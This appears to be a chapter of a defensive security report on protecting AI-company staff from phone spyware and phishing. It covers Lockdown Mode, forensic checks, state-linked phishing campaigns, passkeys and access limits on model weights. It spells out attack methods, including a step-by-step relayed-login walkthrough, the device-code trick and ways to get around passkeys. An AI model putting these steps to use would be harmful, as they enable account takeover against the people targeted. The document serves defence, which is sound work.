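Until November 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had hacked a device in Lockdown Mode. In March, Apple said it knew of no successful attack on such a device with mercenary spyware, the kind that companies sell to governments. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026), Amnesty International's security lab had seen no such case either. Citizen Lab had confirmed that the mode blocked two attacks, one with Pegasus and one with Predator, and Google had found spyware that stopped its attack when it detected the mode.

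The attacks that Lockdown Mode has blocked are stronger evidence that it works than the lack of known successful attacks. Few people turn the mode on, and an attacker who could get past it would use the method sparingly and hide it well.

Calif, a California security company, published a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that it had jailbroken with Lockdown Mode on. A jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions and gives full control of the operating system, which spyware also needs. BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* describes how Calif sent the phone a malicious PDF by AirDrop, Apple's short-range file sharing, and the user accepted it. The phone had downloaded iOS 27.2 but not installed it. When Calif then installed the update, the jailbreak survived, as MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) also reports.

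The demonstrated attack required the user to accept a file, so it was not zero-click, and the sender had to be nearby. Tamindir's *Kilit Modu Açık iPhone 18 Pro Jailbreak Edildi* gives AirDrop's range as ten metres and notes that nobody outside Calif knows whether the attack works on a phone that already runs iOS 27.2. Calif has not published the technical details. Apple had not commented when BGR wrote, but it had released iOS 27.2.1, which may or may not contain a fix.

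A skilled team has got past Lockdown Mode on its own phone, but there is still no public case of spies or criminals doing so, and staff at an AI company should keep using it. They should also turn off AirDrop reception, since someone sitting near them in a café could send them a file. Lockdown Mode blocks PDFs in Messages, but AirDrop is not on Apple's list of restrictions.

### Updates, memory protection and restarts

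Installing updates quickly stops the cheapest attacks, including those that use Coruna and DarkSword. A company can enforce this by blocking work email and other services on any phone that is more than a few days behind on updates. The drawbacks for users are restarts at inconvenient times and, occasionally, an app that stops working.

Old phones can undermine this policy. On 28 September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw that attackers may already have used against specific people. Calif's research page describes a possible zero-click path through WhatsApp, so Lockdown Mode might not cover the flaw. iPhones from 2018 that can't run newer systems got the fix four weeks later, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). Owners of those phones who installed every update on release day were still exposed for the four weeks, while attackers could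 study the fix on newer phones to find the flaw.

Newer iPhones, starting with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, also have Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement. Many exploits make a program read or write memory that it should not touch. With this protection, the phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program can use the block only if its request carries the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a program that runs past the end of one block fails at the next. The phone also changes the tag when it reuses a block, which defeats attacks that rely on an old reference to it. A mismatch crashes the program and leaves a log entry.

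The protection is always on and requires only a newer phone. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* shows where it stops six real exploit chains, and says that Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild old chains by swapping in new flaws and failed each time. Apple was testing its own product, and outsiders have since done better. In May 2026, Calif reported an exploit that worked on a Mac despite the protection, though it required an account on the machine. Calif had built it within a week with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By October, Calif could jailbreak an iPhone 18 Pro, and a week later it attacked another new model through Signal and iMessage. iOS 27.2 fixed most of the flaws involved.

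Memory Integrity Enforcement probably still stops criminals who reuse existing tools, which matters a great deal now that those tools are common. It offers less assurance against a state that has both good engineers and a capable AI model.

Restarting a phone takes a minute and removes spyware that exists only in memory, such as that used in Operation Triangulation. The attacker must then infect the phone again and risk a visible mistake. A daily restart is worthwhile for people on the list, but Calif's October jailbreak persisted after a restart, and restarting can also erase evidence an examiner needs.

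### How to find an infection

**Threat notifications.** Apple, Google and WhatsApp all send threat notifications, and they can see patterns across many accounts that no employer can. A warning means that somebody probably tried to attack the user, but it doesn't prove that the attack worked. Staff should first confirm the warning by signing in to their account themselves, because phishers can send fake ones, and then report it to the security team the same day. Apple also sends reminders to update. heise's *Apple* reports that it sent these to iPhones with old software in March 2026. Such reminders are not evidence that anyone has targeted the owner.

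**Logs and crashes.** The owner exports a backup or a diagnostic file, and software searches it for web addresses, program names and other traces of known spyware. The software can also flag unusual crashes. This takes minutes and suits large numbers of phones. But it works best on spyware that somebody has already studied. Crashes can also have causes other than spyware, which is why iVerify's NICKNAME findings are disputed.

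Security software may eventually be able to monitor a running iPhone directly. In September 2026 Calif reported that Endpoint Security, the framework such software uses on Macs, had appeared in a test version of iOS 27.2.

In a **full forensic examination**, a specialist copies as much of the storage as the phone model allows and builds a timeline of which programs ran, which files changed and where the phone sent data. The owner has to hand over the passcode and go without the phone, possibly for days. Even this examination can miss spyware that deletes its traces, so an examiner who finds nothing can honestly report only that they found no trace of spyware, not that the phone is clean.

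### What a flagged phone means

Suppose a company checks 2,000 phones, five of them infected. Its test catches 90% of infected phones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 19.95 | 24.45 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 1,975.05 | 1,975.55 |
| Total | 5 | 1,995 | 2,000 |

The chance that a flagged phone is infected is 4.5 ÷ 24.45, or about 18%. Although the test is right about 99% of the time, most alarms are false because healthy phones far outnumber infected ones. The assumed infection rate of five in 2,000 is also high. At the rate iVerify found among consumer iPhones, 1.07 per 1,000, only about 9% of flagged phones would be infected.

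A company that treats each alarm as a confirmed infection will therefore take uninfected phones from about 20 people, and staff will soon stop cooperating. The flagged phones need a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag on average about 4.05 of the infected phones and 0.2 of the healthy ones, so a phone flagged by both tests has about a 95% chance of being infected.

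That figure assumes that the two tests' false alarms are independent. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about ten healthy phones remain and the probability is only 29%. Running the same software again is therefore almost useless. The second test should look at different evidence, which is a good reason to run quick log checks on all 2,000 phones and a full examination on the 24 or 25 flagged.

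The probability that a phone is infected after a log check depends on how likely infection was beforehand, as well as on the check's accuracy. Suppose an administrator has received a genuine threat notification and there is an even chance that the phone is infected. A positive log check raises that probability to 99%, while a negative one lowers it to about 9%, which is still far too high for someone who can reach model weights. That phone should go straight to full examination whatever the quick check finds.

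### Should an employer inspect private phones?

Many employees will object to any inspection of their phones, with good reason. A phone can hold medical results, union business, messages to a lawyer or journalist, and private messages from relatives who never agreed to the inspection. Consent is doubtful when the person asking controls the employee's salary, and European data protection authorities generally doubt that employees can give it freely. A company that inspects phones could also find out who has complained about it to a regulator.

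One infected private phone in a meeting exposes everybody in the room, and this is the company's best argument for searching private phones. But the company can prevent that exposure by having staff leave their phones outside and by keeping work logins off them. It then has little need to search anyone's private phone.

| Arrangement | What the company can check | Effect on privacy | Main weakness |
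|---|---|---|---|
| Employer-owned phones | The whole phone, at any time, under a written policy | Small, if staff keep their private lives off it | The private phone remains unchecked |
| Voluntary checks by the employer | Private phones whose owners agree | Serious, because colleagues may see the data | People may refuse, or agree only because they feel they must |
| Voluntary checks by an outside examiner | The same phones, usually in more depth | Smaller, if the company receives only the result | It costs more, and the examiner becomes a target too |

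The best combination is probably employer-owned phones with compulsory checks for people on the list, and free outside examinations of private phones for anyone who wants one. The contract should let the examiner tell the company only whether the phone was infected, since when, and whether it held work information. The examiner should also delete the copy of the phone's data by a fixed date. This approach will miss some infected phones, but so would compulsory searches, since a person with something to hide can bring a different phone.

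### After a confirmed infection

As with a hidden microphone, nobody should mention the discovery near the phone.

1. **Isolate the phone.** Someone takes it away from places where people talk and puts it in a shielded bag with a battery pack. Flight mode isn't enough, because spyware could fake it, much as Jamf faked Lockdown Mode. The bag stops transmission but not recording, so the phone needs a quiet room as well.
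2. **Keep it for examination.** Nobody should restart, update or erase it. Recent iPhones restart by themselves after about three days without being unlocked, so the examiner should get the phone well before then. It should not go back into use afterwards, given that Calif's jailbreak survived both a restart and an update.
3. **Replace credentials.** Administrators do this as they would after finding a bug, but for everything stored on the phone and not only what someone said aloud. The owner also removes unknown linked devices from messaging apps and creates a new backup key. This can't wait for the full forensic report, since stolen logins work from anywhere.
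4. **Work out what it heard.** The period starts at the earliest trace of infection or, if the logs do not go back that far, at the last time the company had good reason to think the phone was clean. The phone's own location history helps to show which meetings it was near. Conversations at home and in the car count too. As at Kaspersky, the list may cover several years.
5. **Look for other victims.** If a message carried the attack, colleagues may have received the same one. If a website did, the company's network records may show who else visited it. People who exchanged messages with the owner need a warning as well, because the attacker can now write to them in the owner's style.

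## How personal information about staff becomes a convincing phishing message

A phishing message is most convincing when it fits something the recipient is already doing, so an attacker wants to know what each employee at an AI facility does, whom they trust and what they expect to receive that week. Much of this information is public, and the attacker can buy, steal or ask for much of the rest.

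### Where the details come from

Professional profiles show job titles, teams, former employers and start dates. Research papers list co-authors and often email addresses, and recorded talks reveal a speaker's current interests and voice. An attacker may need only this public information to reach the right people. In its *Security Brief*, the email security company Proofpoint reports that almost all the recipients' addresses in the campaigns it studied from one suspected Chinese group appeared to be public. Job advertisements reveal less about individuals but more about the facility, because a company hiring an experienced administrator usually names the systems the person will run.

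Different details suit different disguises:

| Detail | Likely source | Approach it makes believable |
|---|---|---|
| Research topic and co-authors | Papers, talks | A request for comments, or an invitation to a conference or committee |
| Job title, team and start date | Professional profile | A recruiter, or the IT department welcoming a new employee |
| Software and suppliers | Job advertisements | A support notice from the supplier |
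| Private email address and phone number | Leaked databases | A message that never passes through the company's filters |
| Home, shift pattern and gym | Brokered location data, fitness apps | A chance meeting, or a call at the end of a night shift |
| Project name and this week's problem | Overheard or stolen conversations | A colleague asking about that problem |

Details in the upper rows are easier to get, but many outsiders could know them. The name of an unreleased project is much more persuasive, because the recipient assumes only a colleague would use it.

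Stolen customer records often link a private email address to a real person. Breached.Company, a website that covers data breaches, describes a theft from the music service SoundCloud that connected email addresses with profile and location details. The thieves published the full set in January 2026. The site offers no measurements to support its claim that such details "dramatically" improve phishing, but the records would help an attacker find an engineer's private address.

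**Location data.** Many phone apps send their users' locations to advertising companies, and brokers sell the data. The records carry an advertising number instead of a name, but this protects people less than it seems to. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A phone's usual location at night is its owner's home, and an address usually leads to a name.

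In 2024 the magazine WIRED and two German newsrooms examined a data broker's free sample of 3.6 billion location points from Germany. They could follow phones from American military sites to private homes. The same method would work on a data centre. A buyer might find 200 phones that visited the site last month, 60 of them on at least ten days. Those 60 would probably belong to staff and regular contractors. If six of them arrived between midnight and five in the morning during a known outage, the buyer would have a short list of the engineers who get called when something breaks.

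Fitness apps can reveal the same routines without a purchase. In January 2018, people noticed that Strava's public map of exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had recorded their runs. A technician who shares a run around the perimeter fence under their real name links that name to the site.

**Fake recruiters.** AI staff change jobs often, so a message from a recruiter seems normal. Recruiters also have a reason to ask what someone works on, which systems they use and who else is on the team. A candidate may answer at length to make a good impression, and expects to open documents and join calls with strangers. In October 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the United Kingdom online, though he did not say how many had replied.

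Some spies may just talk to people. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI has trained its staff with the example of a stranger who brings a child to a San Francisco playground, makes friends with an employee and asks about work. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. OpenAI's reported instructions, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, include leaving clothes with the company logo at home, using privacy screens on laptops and phones on public transport, and wiping whiteboards after meetings in case a spy has recruited the cleaners.

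These are training scenarios, and neither article documents a real playground spy. The public record now includes an alleged bug at a leading AI company, however. In late 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI employee, with trying to record audio using a device hidden behind a television in one of the company's conference rooms. Nobody has shown that the device recorded anything useful or that he worked for anyone else. He is charged under a federal recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and his lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character".

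A bug or an infected phone can supply the details in the last row of the table, which are not available from any public source. The two best-documented campaigns against people who work on AI did not need either one.

### TA419 and the invitation from Lynne Parker

In July 2026 a small number of American specialists in AI policy received friendly emails that appeared to come from well-known people in their field. The supposed senders included Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) identifies the real senders as a group that the company calls TA419 and considers aligned with China.

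The first emails invited the recipient to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee", which did not exist, or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls. They contained no malicious links, and only people who replied received a link, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). An email filter has little to detect in an ordinary invitation. The attackers also learn from a reply that the address works and the target is interested, and they can then send the link in a conversation the target has chosen to continue.

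TA419 had tried a similar approach in February. It posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank with the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". The US military's use of Claude was being publicly debated at the time, so an expert would have found the request plausible. Public information about Anthropic's staff had helped the attacker impersonate one of them to someone outside the company.

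The July campaign aimed at fewer than ten people in a handful of organisations. Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler said the email from "Parker" had "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked other people in the field and learned that it came from an impostor. Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name.

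A vague unease made Engler suspicious, but he caught the deception by checking with other people. Someone busier, or less familiar with how Parker writes, might not have noticed anything odd. Replying to the email to ask whether Parker had sent it would have been useless, because the impostor would have answered. Proofpoint therefore advises people to verify unexpected approaches through "another independent medium", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*.

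TA419's known targets worked on regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, not on running data centres or handling model weights. Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". The group has also targeted defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. The campaign is therefore good evidence of how a capable group approaches people who know about AI, but it does little to show that the group is attacking AI facilities.

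Proofpoint attributes TA419 to China based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. Infosecurity Magazine describes Proofpoint's report as the first public one on the group, so outsiders have had little to compare it with, and Beijing has long denied any cyberespionage. The method has precedents. In 2025, suspected Chinese hackers posed as John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, in emails to government agencies, law firms and think tanks, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025). The law firm Paul Hastings notes that Iranian and North Korean groups pose as journalists and scholars for the same purpose.

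It is unclear whether anyone gave TA419 a password. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* says that specialists had found no confirmation of a successful break-in. But it is a weak source for the outcome, because it describes a malicious document where the fuller accounts describe a link to a fake login page.

### How a relayed login works, step by step

The false login page in the TA419 campaign did more than collect passwords. It passed everything the target typed to the real Microsoft, and passed Microsoft's questions back. Specialists call this an adversary-in-the-middle attack. In TA419's version it went as follows:

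1. **The link.** The target clicks a shortened link and passes a check for automated visitors, behind what looks like a loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.
2. **The false window.** A page appears that resembles a OneDrive folder with documents in it. When the target opens one, a Chrome window seems to pop up with Microsoft's login form. The window is only a drawing inside the attackers' web page, and so is any address it displays.
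3. **The password.** The target types a password. The attackers' server immediately enters it on Microsoft's genuine login page.
4. **The code.** Microsoft asks for a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code. The server shows the request to the target, who expects it and types the code. The server submits it while it is still valid.
5. **The cookie.** Microsoft has now received the right password and code, so it issues a session cookie. It sends the cookie to the attackers' server, because that is the computer that logged in. The server has also accepted the "Keep me signed in" option, which makes the cookie last longer.
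6. **The account.** The attackers load the cookie into their own browser and open the target's account, with no further request for a password or code.

The code fails because it proves that the target has the right phone but doesn't verify which website is requesting it. A passkey would stop the relay.

Attackers don't need a government's resources to do this. One commercial kit, Tycoon 2FA, once accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked and reached more than 500,000 organisations a month, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Detecting Tycoon 2FA AiTM attacks across Entra ID and Google Workspace*. Microsoft, Europol and others seized over 300 of its web addresses in March 2026, but its operators adapted within weeks.

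A stolen cookie can also keep working after the victim changes their password. The French security firm Lexfo found a criminal's kit that set captured Microsoft cookies to last a year. The Hacker News' *Misconfigured Server Reveals Three Evilginx Phishing Operations Targeting Microsoft 365* (2026) reports Lexfo's warning that such a login could stay usable for months, unless the victim's employer has access rules that force Microsoft to keep checking open sessions.

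A related trick uses Microsoft's real login page instead of a false one. Microsoft lets people sign in on devices without a proper keyboard by typing a short code on another device. The attacker starts such a login, obtains a code and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's page, supposedly to confirm their identity. Entering the code approves the attacker's login. Checking the web address does not help, and neither does a passkey, because the victim really is on Microsoft's website. Of the three criminal operations Lexfo uncovered, the one using this method had captured far more logins than the other two.

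### UNK_SweetSpecter and OpenAI

The public record contains one phishing campaign by a suspected state-linked group against the staff of a leading AI company. In May 2024 Proofpoint saw phishing emails sent to fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to be directly connected to a single American AI organisation. It named the group UNK_SweetSpecter, using "UNK" for a cluster of activity it has not yet seen enough of to assign a number. That October OpenAI confirmed in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that the group had targeted some of its employees.

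The sender claimed to be a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a compressed file called "some problems". Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a document listing error messages from ChatGPT. Opening it would also have installed SugarGh0st, a program that let the attackers control the Windows computer, including by recording keystrokes, taking screenshots and copying files.

This disguise required little inside knowledge. Staff at a company with millions of users expect complaints, and a complaint normally comes with evidence attached. In the emails, the senders also said they wanted to reach "technical personnel". Proofpoint concluded that the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but said it could not link the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. It had even less evidence about who the attackers were, mainly traces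 of the Chinese language in earlier campaigns.

Proofpoint did not consider the malware sophisticated, and OpenAI said its existing security controls had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes. But the attackers had also written to some employees' personal accounts, which a company's filters do not cover, and OpenAI did not say what happened to those messages. TA419's first emails would have been harder to filter because they had no attachments.

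OpenAI also found that users of accounts on the same infrastructure had asked ChatGPT for themes that would interest government employees, attachment names that filters would not block, and new versions of a job recruitment message. OpenAI judged that the answers gave them nothing they could not have found elsewhere. But the recruitment message shows that a group which had targeted AI staff was also preparing to use a false recruiter, though OpenAI does not say who the targets were.

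### Suppliers, contractors and help desks

A well-defended AI company depends on other firms that may be easier to deceive. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen names, email addresses and approximate locations of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed website traffic. Mixpanel traced the theft to phishing by text message. The attacker never entered OpenAI's systems, but the stolen records were useful for further phishing.

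Chip makers are another target. OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry and wanted help with phishing and programming. Their activity overlapped with that of two groups known to security firms, and at least one user had registered with an email address reportedly used to send phishing messages.

The evidence on companies that build and power data centres is less direct. The security firm Arctic Wolf has followed a wave of phishing by phone, or "vishing", against mostly American companies in industries that include construction, engineering and property management. Help Net Security's *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (2026) describes how a caller claims to be from the employee's own IT department and offers help with setting up a passkey or another login check. The caller then sends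 a link to a page with the company's name in its address. The page relays the employee's login to Microsoft during the call.

Once inside, the attackers search the company's shared files systematically before copying anything in bulk. They want money and threaten to publish what they take. Arctic Wolf does not mention data centres, but a contractor's shared files could well contain floor plans, cable routes and access schedules for one. An AI company should therefore find out who else has copies of its drawings.

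An attacker can also call the help desk and pose as an employee who has lost a phone or forgotten a password. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has seen criminals shift since mid-2025 towards deceiving people by phone and abusing help-desk procedures to get into company accounts. A caller who knows an employee's full name, manager and start date sounds genuine, but all three may be on a public profile, so a help desk should not accept any of them as proof of identity.

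Attackers who phish by phone need a web address that resembles the company's own. A specialist quoted in ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* says these addresses often appear before the first call. A company can therefore get early warning by watching for new registrations that contain its name, and it can block those addresses.

Attackers have been more patient with energy companies, on which data centres depend. ITPro's *Microsoft warns of rising AitM phishing attacks on energy sector* describes emails about a confidential proposal sent from a trusted partner's hijacked account. In one case the attackers used a stolen account to send more than 600 further messages to the victim's contacts. When recipients wrote back to ask whether the message was real, the attackers reassured them from the same account and deleted the exchange, so checking by reply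 would not have exposed the fraud.

Criminals also exploit the popularity of AI companies. Arab 48's *مؤتمرات وهمية* (2026) reports on fake invitations to OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic events. One invitation promised three free months of ChatGPT Pro. The registration site used a relayed login against visitors who chose Google and the device-code trick against those who chose Microsoft. The campaign targets companies of all kinds, but an AI facility's suppliers are more likely than most companies to expect such an invitation.

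### Experiments on AI-written phishing

Personal research used to take an attacker hours per target, which limited spear-phishing to people worth the effort. The best-known test of whether AI removes that limit is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), by Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues. Their software searched the web for information about each of 101 volunteers, built a profile and wrote a message to match. It found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups and counted how many clicked the link:

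| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a human correcting it | 56% |

With about 25 people in a group, a result of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The test therefore shows that AI was not dramatically worse than human experts, but not that it was equally good. The gap between personalised and generic messages is too large to be chance. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, and staff with security training may behave differently.

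Later tests using different methods point to the same conclusion. In 2025 Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, compared simulated attacks written by AI with those written by its own experts. The AI's attacks had been 31% less effective in 2023 and were 24% more effective by March 2025. These figures are relative, so they don't show what share of people clicked, and Hoxhunt profits from concern about phishing. The same year, Reuters journalists worked with Heiding to send chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked. The emails were aimed at older people in general and not based on research into each recipient, which may be why the click rate was closer to that of the generic emails of 2024 than to that of the personalised ones.

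The models in these tests are now old, so the results probably understate how well current ones write and research. The bigger change for an AI facility is likely to be that each message takes less effort. An attacker who can prepare a researched message for every employee no longer has to guess which administrator matters, and can also target junior staff and contractors who previously weren't worth the time.

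### Cloned voices

A familiar voice is no longer reasonable proof of who is calling. In 2024, OpenAI said one of its tools could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, and many senior AI researchers have hours of talks and podcasts online.

In December 2025 the FBI warned that people had been impersonating senior American officials since 2023, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances. The impostor would begin with a topic the target knew about and soon suggest moving to an encrypted messaging app. There the impostor would ask, for example, for a login code that gave access to the target's contacts, or for an introduction to somebody else. The impostor then chose new targets from those contacts.

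The warning shows that criminals or spies use cloned voices against real people, but it doesn't give a success rate. Attackers don't always need a cloned voice. Few employees know the voices of everyone on their company's help desk, so a confident stranger can pass as a member of it, and Help Net Security's account of the help-desk calls does not mention cloning. Cloning matters more when the attacker impersonates a particular person, such as the head of a research team calling an administrator late at night with an urgent request, because the recognisable voice discourages the administrator from checking.

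### Clicks and break-ins

The experiments measured how many recipients clicked, but the researchers did not go on to break into anyone's account, so a 54% click rate is not the chance that a phishing campaign succeeds. Investigations of real attacks count the accounts that attackers entered but rarely reveal how many people received the messages, so they seldom provide a success rate either.

In April 2026 Tyler Buchanan, a member of the criminal group Scattered Spider, pleaded guilty over text-message phishing carried out in the summer of 2022. According to Krebs on Security, the messages let the group into at least a dozen major technology companies. His guilty plea makes this the best available evidence that phishing works against firms with professional security teams.

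The security firm Huntress measured a more recent campaign in detail. Between July and September 2026 one attacker used stolen sessions to sign in to Microsoft accounts at 79 organisations, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) reports. Most of the interest for a defender lies in what happened next:

- **Speed.** In one case the attacker was using the account 12 minutes after the victim reached the second login check, and in another after four minutes.
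- **Staying in.** At 19 organisations someone wiped the victim's login checks within three hours and registered a new one. That access survives a password change.
- **Hiding.** The attacker set up mailbox rules that deleted incoming messages or moved them to folders that few people open, so victims missed part of their own mail.

The attacker made 497 successful sign-ins and more than 200,000 failed ones by reusing stolen sessions, many of which had presumably expired. The success rate of about 0.25% therefore doesn't measure how easily people were deceived.

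A simple calculation shows why the step between a click and a login matters. Suppose an attacker writes to ten administrators and needs only one of them to complete a fake login. Suppose also that the administrators decide independently, and that a third of those who click go on to complete the login.

| Message | Chance that at least one clicks | Chance that at least one logs in |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, 12% click | 72% | 34% |
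| Personalised, 54% click | More than 99.9% | 86% |

The assumption that a third of those who click would log in is invented, and the chance of success would be lower if colleagues warned one another. But even if only one in ten of those who click logged in, the personalised message would still succeed about 43% of the time.

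## Making logins hold when someone is deceived

Suppose an attacker writes to 200 people at an AI facility, and each has a 2% chance of believing the message and completing a false login. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If the company halves each person's risk to 1%, the attacker still succeeds about 87% of the time. To lower that to 10%, the company would have to cut each person's risk to about one in 1,900.

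The calculation assumes the 200 people decide independently, but they may all get the same message. If half of all messages fooled 4% of readers and the other half fooled nobody, the average would still be 2%, but the chance of at least one success would fall to about 50%. That is still far too high where a login can lead to model weights. The company therefore has to assume somebody will believe a false message, and make sure the attacker gains little from it.

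### How a passkey ties a login to one website

A passkey consists of two matching keys. The private key stays secret, and the website gets the public key, which can only check signatures made with the private one. A hardware security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that keeps private keys separate from the computer. Both rely on the standard in W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), which works roughly like this:

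1. **Registration.** The employee logs in to the genuine site, and the device creates a pair of keys for that site alone. The site stores the public key with the employee's account.
2. **Challenge.** At the next login the site sends a new random number, so a recording of an earlier login is useless.
3. **Address.** The browser passes on the challenge together with the address of the site it is connected to. It takes the address from the connection and ignores whatever the page displays.
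4. **Consent.** The employee touches the key or unlocks it with a PIN or fingerprint.
5. **Signature.** The device signs a reply that covers both the challenge and the address. The site checks the signature and logs the employee in.

A false page that relays logins fails at the third step. The attacker can fetch a real challenge from Microsoft and pass it on, but the victim's browser is connected to the attacker's address, for which the device has no key. If the page requests the key for Microsoft's address, the browser blocks the request. Even an employee who believes the page is real has no code to type in or read out.

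NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if it protects the user "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Codes from a text message or an authenticator app don't qualify, because attackers can relay them. In April 2026, Microsoft saw a relayed-login campaign that targeted more than 35,000 people at over 13,000 organisations in two days, with emails about an invented misconduct case. Microsoft doesn't say how many lost their accounts.

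Many passkeys sync to all of a person's devices through a cloud account, so anyone who takes over that account may get the passkeys too. NIST accepts copyable keys only at the lower two of its three assurance levels. Administrators at an AI facility should have hardware keys that never release the private key. In one of W3C's examples, the employer mails a key that is already set up and sends a temporary PIN separately, so a thief who intercepts the parcel can't use the key.

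NIST also describes a stricter method, which ties the reply to the encrypted connection as well as to the site. It works even against an attacker who has fraudulently obtained a security certificate for the genuine address. US government smart cards use this method, and it would suit connections to the servers that hold model weights.

### Ways around a passkey

**Weaker login methods.** Many accounts that have a passkey also accept a password and a code. An attacker can use a fake page to show a false passkey error, ask for the password and code instead, and relay them to the real site. Proofpoint's *Don't Phish-let Me Down* shows that this is possible, although Proofpoint had not seen it in a real attack at the time and still recommends passkeys. The remedy is to remove the weaker methods, at least for everyone with sensitive access. Each of these people needs two hardware keys, with the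 spare in a safe, so that losing one doesn't lock them out.

**Account recovery and help desks.** If a caller claims to have lost both keys, the help desk should end the call and call back on a number the company had on file well before the request. It should not accept a familiar voice as proof of identity. NIST bars voice comparison even for automated logins, and a help-desk worker usually has less to compare the voice with than an automated system does.

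A call-back fails if the attacker has taken over the employee's phone number or infected the phone. People who can access model weights should therefore replace a lost key in person and show identification. An engineer who loses both keys at midnight may have to wait until morning, so the company needs a second engineer on call.

Attackers who get into an account may also register their own key, much as in the campaign that Huntress measured. A company can prevent this by requiring an existing hardware key to add a new one, and by alerting the account's owner on every device.

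**Malicious apps.** An attacker may be able to get into an account without imitating the login page, by persuading an employee to approve a malicious app. The employee receives a link to a harmless-looking app, say for meeting notes, and logs in on the genuine site with a passkey. The site then shows a request for the app to read the employee's email and files. If the employee agrees, the app gets its own access token, which can keep working after a password change. Only a few administrators should be able to approve apps, and they should regularly review the ones already connected. Attackers also abuse device-code logins on the genuine site. The company can block these logins except for equipment that has no keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen.

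**Stolen session cookies.** A passkey protects the login, but malware on the computer can steal session cookies afterward. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) describes how the malware copies cookies from the files and memory where the browser keeps them, and how criminals then sell them.

Device-bound sessions make such a cookie much less useful. The browser creates a private key in the computer's security hardware, and the website issues cookies that expire quickly. Before each renewal, the browser has to prove it still has the key, so a thief on another computer can use the cookie only until it expires. Google made the feature public for Chrome on Windows in April 2026 (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, 2026). It became the default for business customers the following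 month (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026).

Google claims only that device-bound sessions reduce the risk. Malware still running on the computer can act through its browser, and the feature works only on websites that support it. It also does little against a relayed login, because the session is then bound to the attacker's computer, which is the one that logs in. A company needs both passkeys and device-bound sessions, and should still end administrators' sessions after a few hours.

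### What one stolen login can reach

Access rules decide how much damage an attacker can do with a stolen login. Keeping the assumption that each person has a 2% chance of giving up a login, the number of people with access makes a large difference:

| People who can copy out the weights | Logins needed | Chance that the attacker gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One | 98% |
| 40 | One | 55% |
| 8 | One | 15% |
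| 8 | Two, because a second person must approve | 1% |

Consider an attacker who steals an administrator's session cookie on a Tuesday evening and wants to download a model.

**Few people with access.** If only eight people can copy the weights, a stolen session cookie probably belongs to someone else. The attacker may be able to restart training jobs or read some internal documents, but has to start again to reach the weights. The drawback is that those eight people become a bottleneck, and obvious targets if their names leak.

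**Approval by two people.** Suppose the cookie does belong to one of the eight. When the attacker requests the download, the system asks a second administrator to approve it. She calls her colleague, who knows nothing about it, so she refuses and the theft fails. Requiring her approval also stops a dishonest administrator from acting alone.

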